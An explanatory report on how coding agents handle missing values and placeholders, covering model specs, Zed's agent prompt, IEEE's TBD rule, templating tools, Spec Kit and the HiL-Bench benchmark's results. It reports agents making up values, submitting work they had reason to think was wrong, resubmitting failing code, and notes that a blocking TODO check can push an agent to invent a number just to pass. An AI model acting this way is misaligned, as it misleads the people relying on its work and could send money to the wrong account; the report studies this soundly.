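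OpenAI has also added a passage on predicting what people want. The model can raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will choose as a choice the user has already made. In the payout account example, an agent may be right that the company will choose the account on its old invoices, but the company hasn't chosen it yet. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for human autonomy as a reason OpenAI wants models to follow instructions over their own view of what is good for society.

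Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how the model should use context, including conversations, memories and other evidence, to understand what people intend. Under this guidance, an agent could infer a retry limit from a team's earlier choices. But Mowshowitz notes that the model shouldn't overgeneralise from context or let it override the details of a request. He also points out a new rule against getting round a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that isn't allowed to choose bank details can't have a second agent choose them.

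The advice on finished work may have been dropped. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, and the preference for immediately usable work was in the style section of the 2025 Spec. The rules on agreed limits were not about style, and the two versions are similar overall, which suggests that something like those rules remains.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies give similar advice about missing information.

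Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent would be reading the invoicing ticket too literally if it launched the service with the word TODO as the retry limit, and too liberally if it took the TODO as permission to redesign the service's error handling. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

Anthropic also recognises that an agent on a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time waiting for a person. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to ask someone a question and working productively in the meantime, or making clear, reversible choices. It should take particular care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This advice supports the overnight plan for the invoicing service, in which the agent sets the retry limit but holds back the launch.

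### Instructions inside products

System prompts are usually more specific. The company behind the code editor Zed publishes the instructions for its built-in agent on a page jokingly titled *Leaked Prompts*. Zed tells the agent to gather enough context to avoid guessing and not to use "placeholders, invented paths, or assumed command arguments" in tool calls. A tool call is a model's request for the harness to do something, such as open a file or run a command. For example, if the agent doesn't know where a configuration file is, it has to search for the file before trying to open it.

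Zed's ban on placeholders in tool calls makes sense because a placeholder there is almost never useful. For example, a command aimed at `/path/to/config` will normally fail. But a TODO in a configuration file may be the most accurate thing the agent can write. Since the agent also edits files through tool calls, a strict reading of the ban would stop it from writing that TODO, though Zed probably didn't intend this.

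Zed also tells the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the task, and to ask only if the information is "genuinely unavailable from the project" or if proceeding without clarification would be risky. The agent should label anything it infers and must not "guess or make up an answer". It should also tell the user if a service needs a secret key.

These instructions make clear how to handle the company name, which the agent can find by searching, and the payout account, which is unavailable and risky to guess. They are less clear about the retry limit. The number isn't in the project, so the agent is allowed to ask, and the ban on guessing suggests it should. But a user who expects the agent to finish on its own may think it asked too soon.

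The prompt itself contains template variables, including {{os}} for the operating system and {{date}} for the current date. Zed's software fills them in before the model reads the prompt. If that step failed, the agent would find placeholders in its instructions, and it could look up both values by running a command.

Anthropic has warned developers in its tool-use documentation that if a request lacks a required parameter, Claude may ask for it or infer a value, and that the larger Opus models are more likely to ask. Developers therefore can't assume that Claude will ask for a missing value just because they marked the parameter as required. If Claude infers the value instead, the tool will receive one in the right form and may have no way to detect that Claude made it up.

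OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide (2025) goes further towards independence, with sample instructions for developers who want an agent to hand work back less often. These tell the agent to keep going when uncertain, choose the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user afterwards. But the guide also advises developers to say which actions are unsafe, and to have an agent ask more readily before a payment than before a search. A developer who copies only the sample instructions would leave out these safeguards.

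Explicit rules like these may be becoming less common. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic had found that rules from different places conflicted. One request might contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", and the model had to decide which to follow. Some of the rules had guarded against the worst mistakes of older models, such as deleting files. For code comments, Anthropic replaced several strict rules with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

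That is reasonable evidence for trusting newer models with comments, where a bad choice is easy to see and fix, but weaker evidence for trusting them with missing account numbers. Anthropic's examples don't cover missing values, and coding tests that supply all the necessary information wouldn't detect a change in how often the model guesses. Anthropic also advises developers not to constrain a model's skills too tightly, except in "highly important areas", and to use a project's instruction file mainly for pitfalls that the model couldn't discover from the code. A rule that agents must never choose bank details would fit both recommendations.

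### Ask first, or assume and report?

None of these companies wants its agents to always ask or always guess, but they differ on what an agent should do by default when a search finds nothing and the harm from a wrong value looks modest. Zed bans guessing, which suggests the agent should ask, while OpenAI's GPT-5 guide tells the agent to choose a value and report it later.

The best argument for asking first is that the person responsible can respond before anything depends on the answer. If the agent instead makes an assumption and reports it afterwards, the reader has to notice the assumption, recognise that it is wrong and undo whatever the agent has built on it. The argument is stronger when the placeholder is visible, because an agent that replaces a deliberate TODO with a number removes the only warning in the file.

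The best argument for filling in a placeholder and reporting the assumption is that the person often knows no more than the agent about what the value should be. Someone who has never thought about retry limits can't give a useful answer to "What should the retry limit be?", but may well object to a limit of 3 after testing a working draft of the service. Asking fewer questions also reduces waiting and lets the person give more attention to those that remain.

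Much of the disagreement is about whether someone will see the value the agent filled in before it can do harm. In programming, a colleague often reviews each change before it goes live, so reporting the value before the launch is nearly as good as asking about it. An agent that can launch the service itself doesn't have that safeguard.

Assuming a value and reporting it works well for the retry limit. The agent sets the limit to 3, mentions this in the handover note and leaves a comment beside the number saying that nobody specified it, so the warning stays in the file. By the earlier figures, asking about the limit in the message about the payout account would take only slightly more staff time on this ticket.

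Assuming a payout account and reporting the assumption fails even if the report is honest, because the service could send the first payment before anyone reads it. The agent could instead deploy the service with payouts switched off and propose an account in its report. This keeps most of the speed, but it amounts to asking first about the account, since no money moves until somebody replies.

A team that wants a single default should base it on what its agents can do without review. If a colleague must approve every change, having the agent fill in the placeholder with an assumption and report it will usually save time. If the agent can move money or launch a service by itself, asking first is the better default. Asking wastes a few minutes when the missing value is minor, such as a retry limit, but it keeps a guessed account number out of a live payment system.

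## How standards, templating software and specification tools treat blanks

Engineers dealt with blanks in specifications long before AI agents did. Like an agent, a programmer who finds a blank can stop, ask, look up the answer or guess. Standards for writing specifications set out what the writer should put beside a blank, while templating software and newer tools for AI agents can check for blanks automatically.

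### The TBD rule

The most useful rule comes from the engineers' association IEEE (1998), in a guide to writing software requirements called IEEE 830. Under this guide, a specification that contains "to be determined", or TBD, is incomplete. IEEE accepts that a TBD is occasionally necessary, but asks the writer to record why nobody has the answer yet, what would settle it, who is responsible and by when. The retry limit in the invoicing file might then look like this:

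```
retry_limit: TBD
# Why: nobody has measured how often requests fail
# To close: take the failure rate from the March load test
# Owner: Priya, by 14 March
```

An agent can do more with this note than with a bare TODO. It can see that the team put off the decision on purpose, so it shouldn't pick a number and delete the note. It can look for the test results and may be able to settle the question itself. If there are no results, it knows whom to ask. In April, it can tell that the decision is overdue.

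Three lines of explanation is a lot to ask for a retry limit. If a writer adds only one, the reason is probably the most useful, because the project's history usually shows who wrote the line and when, but the reason may not be written down anywhere.

*Self-Destruct TBDs* (2018), a practitioner's blog post, accepts that a team may have good reasons to start work with TBDs still in the specification, particularly where the exact value isn't critical to fundamental design decisions. A retry limit is such a value, because changing it later means editing one number. The choice between paying by bank transfer and paying by card probably isn't, since much of the code would depend on the answer.

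IEEE also suggests ranking requirements as essential, conditional or optional. This would help an agent that can't judge by itself how harmful a wrong value would be. If the team had marked the payout account as essential and the footer as optional, the agent would know that the footer could be filled in later. IEEE observes that customers may react more readily to a prototype than to a written specification, which supports showing people a working draft with its assumptions stated.

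ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), is the current edition of the standard that succeeded IEEE 830. It keeps the principle that a complete set of requirements contains no TBDs. It also allows for several rounds to resolve them, and the acceptable delay depends on the risks and on any other work held up by the TBD. ISO lists a draft replacement as under committee review.

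NASA's software handbook treats more than ten TBDs and similar marks in a requirements document as a warning sign. This threshold may help a manager who oversees many projects, but it won't help an agent decide what to do about any one blank, because one missing account number matters more than eleven missing footers.

### Strict and lenient templates

Templating software takes a text with named slots and fills them in. If a slot has no value, the software has to do something, and programmers can usually choose what. Jinja2, a popular templating library for the Python language, shows the difference in three lines:

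```python
from jinja2 import Environment, StrictUndefined
Environment().from_string("Pay {{ company }} now").render()
Environment(undefined=StrictUndefined).from_string("Pay {{ company }} now").render()
```

Nobody has supplied a value for `company`. The second line uses Jinja2's default setting and produces "Pay  now", with an empty string where the name should be. The third line uses the StrictUndefined setting and stops with an error that names the missing variable.

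The default is convenient for web pages, where a missing middle name shouldn't stop the whole page from rendering. It would be a bad choice for the invoicing service, because it replaces a visible placeholder with an unmarked gap. Jinja2 also has a DebugUndefined setting, which leaves `{{ company }}` in the output so the next reader can still see it.

A template's writer can supply a fallback as well. With `{{ retry_limit | default(3) }}`, Jinja2 uses 3 if `retry_limit` is undefined, even under StrictUndefined. A colleague can review that default in the template, but someone who sees only the output can't tell whether the team chose 3 for this service or never set a value.

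Helm, which installs software on the Kubernetes system for running programs across many machines, lets the writer be strict about individual values. Like Jinja2, it normally renders a missing value as nothing. The `required` function changes that:

```
payout_account: {{ required "Ask finance for the payout account" .Values.payoutAccount }}
```

If the account number is missing or empty, Helm shows the message and stops before it sends anything to Kubernetes. This works well for an agent because the person who wrote the template probably knew that a wrong account would be far worse than a wrong footer, so the agent doesn't have to work that out. The instruction "Ask finance" also helps, because an agent that reads only "value required" may look for any number that makes the error disappear.

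But `required` checks only that a value is present, so Helm would accept the word TODO or a row of zeros.

### Dummy values that a program can recognise

A program can reliably recognise a dummy value if somebody has reserved it for that purpose. RFC 2606, by Eastlake and Panitz, reserves example.com, among other domain names. The later RFC 5737 reserves three blocks of 256 internet addresses for use in documentation: those that start with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 or 203.0.113.

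Since nobody should give these addresses to a real machine on the public internet, a program can recognize them by comparing the first three numbers with a short list, without judging whether an address looks fake. By contrast, 10.0.0.1 appears in many tutorials and many real office networks, so a program that finds it in a configuration file can't tell whether it is an example or a real address.

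Without such a list for bank account numbers, a program has to look for suspicious patterns, such as one digit repeated nine times. Checksums, which catch many typing errors, aren't much help. US bank routing numbers also have nine digits, $d_1$ to $d_9$, and a valid one must make

$$3(d_1+d_4+d_7) + 7(d_2+d_5+d_8) + (d_3+d_6+d_9)$$

a multiple of 10. Nine zeros give 0, which passes.

A team can avoid the problem by using a dummy value that is sure to fail. If the invoicing file contained `payout_account: ACCOUNT-NOT-SET`, any check for nine digits would reject it. People copy sample keys and similar values into live systems, so a dummy value that breaks the launch is safer than one that looks valid.

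### Spec Kit, step by step

Most requests to coding agents don't contain placeholders. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* gives the example of "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the user may not find out until the work is well advanced. To address this, GitHub offers Spec Kit, a free toolkit that has an agent write a specification before it writes code. Spec Kit also turns unmarked gaps into visible placeholders.

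The user runs a series of commands, each with written instructions for the model. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* lists the full sequence as `constitution`, `specify`, `clarify`, `plan`, `checklist`, `tasks`, `analyze`, `implement` and `converge`. The `constitution` command sets out the project's principles. The `specify` command then turns the user's description into a specification, and the placeholders first appear at this step.

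When the agent lacks an important detail, it writes a NEEDS CLARIFICATION marker with a question inside. A Spec Kit guide on the documentation platform Mintlify shows one in a login requirement that didn't specify whether users should have passwords, sign in through an outside service, or both. For the invoicing service, the agent might write `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: which account should receive payouts?]`.

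Under an early version of Spec Kit's *spec template*, the agent had to mark every assumption it would otherwise have to make, and not guess. The matching *plan template* stopped with an error if any markers remained after the research stage. Later instructions allow at most three markers per specification and have the agent make informed guesses about most other details. The agent should mark a blank only if it has several reasonable answers, no sensible default and a large effect on the product. Questions about scope take priority, followed by security and privacy.

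These rules suit the invoicing service fairly well. The payout account has no sensible default, so it should get a marker, while the retry limit can take a common value that the agent records as an assumption. The fixed limit on markers is harder to defend, because if a specification lacked four bank details, guessing the fourth would be just as dangerous as guessing the first.

The `clarify` command comes before planning. Under the instructions in *speckit-clarify*, the agent asks up to five targeted questions and writes the answers into the specification, where another agent can later read them instead of asking again. The agent looks for TODO markers, vague words such as "robust", and topics the specification doesn't cover. It leaves out minor matters such as the format of log files, according to Mintlify, and the limit of five applies to each session, so the user can run the command again.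 The user can also skip the step, but the agent must then warn that more rework is likely.

Asking at this stage makes sense given what Gulati and colleagues found about early answers, since no code yet depends on a wrong assumption.

After `plan` sets out the technical approach, `checklist` produces questions about the quality of the requirements for a human reviewer to tick off, and `tasks` breaks the work down. The agent then runs `analyze`, which looks for contradictions and gaps. Reimes (2026) copied the full instructions for `analyze` into another project in *feat(agent): add speckit agents for task generation and issue creation*. These instructions list TODO, TKTK (a journalist's mark for text still to come), ??? and bracketed placeholders among the things to flag. The agent reports up to 50 problems individually and does not change anything.

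An older edition of GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* explains that `analyze` runs before implementation because the team can still adjust the plan and the tasks then. But the command's instructions don't make an unresolved placeholder critical in itself, and the agent recommends fixing problems before implementation only if some are critical. `analyze` also reads only the specification, the plan, the task list and the project's principles. In the invoicing example, the blanks are in a configuration file, so `analyze` would find them only if somebody had repeated them in one of those documents.

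Before the agent writes code, the `implement` command also looks at the checklists and, if any box is unticked, asks the user whether to proceed. One box in the built-in list confirms that no clarification markers remain. If that box is ticked by mistake, the agent can continue with a marker still in the specification. The Spec Kit collaborator mnriem (2026), in *Re-validate spec quality checklist after clarify updates spec*, pointed out that the built-in list could become out of date after `clarify` changed the specification, and proposed checking it again. GitHub now says that both `specify` and `clarify` maintain this list, so the agent is largely checking its own work.

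Finally, `converge` compares the finished code with the specification and adds tasks for anything missing. It could detect that the service still lacks a retry limit, but the task it adds wouldn't include the number the team wants.

GitHub also offers a shorter path for smaller features, without `clarify`, `checklist` or `analyze`. GitHub's *Reference* recommends adding those steps for anything with "meaningful ambiguity". This is a better test than size, because the invoicing ticket is small, but a wrong guess about one of its blanks could send the company's money to a stranger.

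It is unclear how much any of this helps. Spec Kit is popular, and GitHub reports on its site that the toolkit has more than 96,000 stars and supports 30 coding agents. Its guides explain why each step should help but don't compare agents that use the steps with agents that don't. A good test would give the same agent the same incomplete tickets, with and without `clarify`, and count the wrong values that reach the finished code. Benchmarks such as SpecBench address a related question, how well models write specifications.

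### What a text search finds and misses

Spec Kit relies on a model to find blanks, but a plain text search takes less computation and gives the same result every time. Bernstein's *spec quality gate*, part of a tool for running coding agents, rejects any specification that still contains TODO, TBD, XXX or `<PLACEHOLDER>`. The check doesn't use a model and adds only milliseconds.

The table compares three checks on the invoicing files. The marker search looks for the strings on Bernstein's list. The wider search adds double braces, lorem ipsum, example.com and repeated digits. Like Helm's `required`, the presence check rejects only missing or empty values. The last two rows cover variations on the original files.

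| In the files | Real problem? | Marker search | Wider search | Presence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `retry_limit: TODO` | Yes | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| `company_name: {{COMPANY_NAME}}` | Yes | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| `payout_account: 000000000` | Yes | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Lorem ipsum in the footer | Yes | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| example.com in the test file | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
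| `payout_account: 482913056`, made up for a demonstration | Yes | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| `retry_limit` line deleted | Yes | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

In the original files, the marker search finds one of the four real blanks. The wider search finds all four but also flags example.com, which is correct where it appears. A team could configure the search to ignore that domain in test files, but it would then miss a test that should use another address. Only the presence check detects the deleted line, because it starts from a list of values the service needs. Since each method catches blanks the other can't, it makes sense to run the presence check alongside a text search.

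None of the three catches the made-up account number, which is the most dangerous entry in the table. IEEE warned in 1998 that "no tool or procedure" ensures a specification is correct, and recommended comparing it with other documents or asking the customer. An agent could compare the number with the accounts the company has registered with its payment provider. If it can't see that list, it has to ask.

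A search for placeholder markers can flag text that isn't a placeholder. GitHub's running example for Spec Kit is a task manager called Taskify, which has a column named "To Do". The code for that column may well contain a constant called TODO, which a marker search would flag every time. A model could probably distinguish the constant from a placeholder, but it might overlook a real TODO in a long file. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring* describes a planned score for whether a plan is ready to hand to an agent, and lists as "TBD" whether simple text rules or a model should calculate it.

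A search that blocks every TODO can also encourage an agent to make up values, because changing `retry_limit: TODO` to `retry_limit: 3` is the quickest way to pass. A better check would accept a TBD that has a reason, an owner and a future date, as IEEE's rule suggests, and block only the work that depends on it. The team could then build and test the invoicing service while the payout account is still TBD, but couldn't launch it.

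## HiL-Bench: coding agents that can ask a human for missing details

A presence check can detect a deleted line only if someone has listed the values the service needs. Most tickets come without such a list, so the agent has to notice missing details as it works and decide whether to ask about them. In April 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, released HiL-Bench (Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark) to test this.

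In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming tasks that leading models could usually solve, removed some of the details or made them unclear, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated colleague about them. Most coding benchmarks supply every detail, so they can't show whether an agent would check its assumptions or guess if details were missing.

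### What counts as a blocker

Half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent fixes real issues in large codebases. The other half come from BIRD, where the agent turns a question in English into an SQL database query. Trained annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap or conflict that the agent must resolve to complete the task correctly.

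Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California lists schools in the south.

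Of the three kinds of blocker in HiL-Bench, only missing information closely resembles `retry_limit: TODO`, and even those gaps are unmarked. Trinh and colleagues prohibited explicit placeholders such as TODO and [REDACTED] in the specifications so that each task would read like a genuine ticket. HiL-Bench therefore measures how agents handle unmarked gaps and unclear wording, and its headline scores combine all three kinds.

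Each blocker also had to meet seven criteria:

- **Realism:** it could plausibly come up in real engineering or data work.
- **Criticality:** without the answer, the result would be wrong or unusable, and not merely in need of polish.
- **Objectivity:** it has one exact answer.
- **Vast search space:** the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every option.
- **Independence:** the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
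- **No contamination:** the answer appears nowhere in the files, database or tests that the agent can see.
- **Non-contrived:** it grows out of the existing task and isn't a requirement that no reasonable engineer would think of.

Most of the blanks in the invoicing service would fail these criteria. The company name is in the repository, and a missing footer slogan would be a cosmetic problem. The retry limit fails because Trinh and colleagues give "3 retries" as an example of a default that experienced developers can guess. Only the payout account could qualify, and only if somebody had deleted the line instead of filling it with zeros.

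This makes HiL-Bench a good test of the most dangerous kind of gap and a poor test of the others. An agent can't infer the answer to a blocker, because the annotators made sure that the evidence isn't there. An agent that picks a sensible value and clearly reports it fails the task, just as it would if it had guessed silently. Questions about things that aren't blockers are penalised, so an agent that asks for the company name would lose some points. However, the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would have found the name.

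HiL-Bench kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% with every answer supplied. The very low scores without the question tool therefore result from how the tasks were selected and are not a finding about the models.

### The simulated colleague

The agent asks its questions through a tool named `ask_human()`. Its instructions state that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should use the tool when it can't find something in the project. The answers actually come from a hidden register rather than a person. Each blocker's entry contains a description of the gap, the exact answer and several ways an agent might phrase the question. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the agent's question with these entries. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it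 receives "irrelevant question".

Questions have to be specific. "Which account should receive the payouts?" would probably get an answer, while "Is there anything I should know about payments?" probably wouldn't, although a real colleague might mention the account. The judging model also matches each question to at most one blocker, so an agent that put all its questions into one message would get only one answer, even though a single message saves a real colleague several interruptions.

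Trinh and colleagues checked the judging model against human labels. Of the questions it accepted, 97% were relevant, and it accepted 91% of all relevant questions. The 9% it rejected matter because an agent needs every answer to pass the task. An agent that asked one perfect question about each of four blockers would get all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴), assuming the errors are independent. The researchers added more phrasings where the model rejected too many good questions, and an agent can rephrase a rejected question and try again.

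Real people sometimes don't know the answer, get tired of questions, or approve a suggestion without reading it. The simulated colleague never does any of these things, so a good score on HiL-Bench may not carry over to a busy team.

### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench has two scores. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Ask-F1 measures the quality of its questions. If $Q$ is the set of questions it asked, $Q_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant ones, $B$ the set of blockers and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those it resolved, then

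$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't earn a high score by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers. Four of the questions address a blocker, so recall is 80% but precision is only 8%, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

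But the formula can also favour an agent that barely asks. If an agent asks one good question about the same task and guesses the other four answers, its precision is 100%, its recall is 20% and its Ask-F1 is 33%. That is more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions and guessed only one answer.

A team's choice of agent depends on the stakes, but Ask-F1 does not account for them because it weights all blockers equally and all wasted questions equally. With the invented figures for the invoicing service, 50 separate interruptions would take 500 minutes of staff time. That would be an absurd amount of time to spend settling a retry limit, but it is only half the expected loss from guessing the payout account.

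### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested four leading models of the time in SWE-agent, a research harness. The table shows each model's pass@3 when it was given all the missing details in advance and when it had to decide when to ask for them.

| Model | Answers supplied | Agent decides | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries (SQL)** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
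| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

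Scale's announcement in April, *HiL-Bench* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reported best results of 38% on SQL and 12% on software engineering. The paper's text still gives those numbers, along with a range of 64% to 91% for models with full information, but its table has the slightly different ones above. In both versions, the models could do most of the work when they had the answers but rarely obtained all of them by themselves.

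The GPT models seldom asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per SQL task. Those tasks have about four blockers each and a question resolves at most one, so it would have failed most of them even if every question had been good. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but about two thirds were irrelevant. Claude asked slightly more questions per task on software (4.7) than on SQL (4.5), but a much smaller share of its software questions was relevant.

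Trinh and colleagues think software engineering is harder because models have seen so many common coding patterns that they can easily make a plausible guess. A phrase like "quick pit stops" is more specific to its database, so it is easier to recognise as undefined. If they are right, agents may do worst with ordinary values such as time limits and file formats, where almost any choice looks reasonable.

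The pass rates are also low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Claude resolved 61% of blockers on SQL. If a task has four blockers and they are independent, an agent with that recall resolves all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and does so at least once in three independent attempts about 36% of the time. Claude's actual pass@3 was 39.3%. With 90% recall, the same calculation gives 96%, so a moderate improvement in asking can produce a much larger improvement in the score.

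This also explains why two agents can have similar pass rates and very different Ask-F1 scores. In a longer list of results, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both solved about 20% of all tasks, but Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. Their recall was much closer, at 48% and 42%. GLM's lower Ask-F1 came mostly from low precision, which takes up the user's time but doesn't make an agent fail a task.

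### Gaps that appear only during the work

Agents can discover many blockers only after they start working. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the question tool but no access to the database or the notes on business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because the request often contained both conflicting statements.

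Some of the fall may simply be because an agent with no database has little to do and may stop before it has thought of many questions. But it makes sense that Claude couldn't ask which of seven similar rating columns to use before it had seen them.

An agent therefore can't resolve all its uncertainty in one round of questions before it starts, which limits how much a step like Spec Kit's `clarify` can help. It also means some questions will come late, and Gulati and colleagues found that late answers are often less useful. An agent can avoid this problem with visible placeholders by searching for them before it starts.

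Recall would probably be higher if the same blockers had a TODO beside them, but HiL-Bench has no such version, so it doesn't measure by how much.

### Knowing about the gap and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. It was consistent when it sorted the same attempts again, and people checked samples of its work, but the breakdown still depends largely on how one model classified the others' failures.

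The GPT models mostly failed because they acted on a wrong belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 used the `economic_resilience` column to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the column did not exist in the live database according to the notes on business rules. In another, it had to find badges for mentorship but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. The question tool barely changed this, since an agent that doesn't suspect a gap has no reason to ask about it.

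Claude more often detected that something was wrong. Elfeki and colleagues report that in 45% of its "alignment failures" it recognised that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. They use "alignment failure" to mean that the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up, cut corners or handed in work it had reason to think was wrong.

That percentage represents 9 of 20 SQL attempts, all from the condition in which Claude had no question tool and so couldn't have asked anybody. With the tool, the count was 8 of 20. The second number is better evidence that Claude sometimes fails to ask when it knows it should, but the sample is small.

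In the typical case, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and submitted an empty result, which is also less reckless than "submitted anyway" suggests. HiL-Bench counts this as a failure, but for the invoicing service an empty account field would be much better than an invented number, as long as Claude passed its reasoning on to the user. On software tasks, the researchers found no attempt in which a model stated that the task was infeasible. Agents submitted code despite evidence that it didn't work, and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes resubmitted it several times after a prompt to reconsider.

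Gemini's failures changed most when it could ask questions. On SQL tasks without the question tool, it often explored but never ran the decisive query. With the tool, it usually ran one, but with wrong details because its questions hadn't gotten it all the information it needed.

### Question tools in everyday harnesses

Few people run coding agents in SWE-agent, so *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tried HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that developers use. Three have a built-in tool for asking the user: `AskUserQuestion` in Claude Code, `requestUserInput` in Codex and `ask_question` in Google's Antigravity. OpenCode has none, so the researchers gave it a copy of `ask_human()`.

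The agents made little use of any of them. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. In SWE-agent, the same models had solved 29% and 27% of the full benchmark. The comparison is rough because the tasks may differ, but it suggests that a commercial harness can make a model less likely to ask.

One reason is that some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation. HiL-Bench's gaps mostly appear during implementation, so the agent may be unable to ask when it needs to. This restriction would do less damage with a visible placeholder, provided the agent looks for placeholders while it is still planning.

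To get the agents to ask more, the researchers added a file of instructions on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt and gave every agent the `ask_human()` tool alongside any built-in one. Codex rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. All the agents asked more often, and those with a built-in tool used the added one much more effectively. Because the tool and the instructions changed together, the overall gains don't show how much each contributed.

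One version of the instructions told the agent that it "MUST ask" or it would fail the task, and forbade it to rely on answers implied by the codebase. With these instructions, Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 and reached its 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%.

Claude Code responded better to a change in the rule for when it could skip a question. The original instructions allowed this if the agent believed it could find the answer in the code. When the researchers replaced this with a rule that even implicit answers in the codebase were not good enough, Claude Code's pass rate improved by 22%. This must be a relative improvement, because its best score was 15%. The same change made no difference to Codex, which was already asking about as much as it was going to.

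So a team can't assume that instructions that work in one harness will work in another, and it should test these instructions on ordinary tickets before copying them. Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps that only a person can fill, so telling an agent that it must ask is always good advice there. On the invoicing ticket, though, these instructions could bring back the needless questions about the company name and example.com.

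A rule closer to Zed's, which has the agent search before asking, would suit most teams better, as long as the question tool stays available throughout the work.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scores have risen a lot since the spring. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder was first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33, Grok 4.7 with 76.00 and Muse Ember with 74.00. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of these four isn't certain. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the leading model on 12 October as built for personal and professional agents.

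The leaderboard covers both pass@3 and Ask-F1 but doesn't label which score its ranked numbers show. The text beside the ranking is out of date. It names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a pass@3 of 24%, while the ranking gives the same model 38.33. Comparing the older models' ranked numbers with their results in the paper helps determine which score the ranking uses.

| Model | Pass@3 in the paper | Ask-F1 in the paper | Recall in the paper | December ranking |
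|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 28 | 18 | 4.33 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7 | 19 | 12 | 6.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 34 | 25 | 9.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15 | 40 | 29 | 18.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 43 | 48 | 35.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 44 | 49 | 38.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 42 | 50 | 41.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 53 | 53 | 39.67 |

The ranking almost certainly uses pass@3. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 score close to their old pass rates and far from their old Ask-F1 scores. The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 and 38.33% is 115), and the margins of error match a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for a share of 300 tasks. Ask-F1 scores would fit that pattern only by coincidence.

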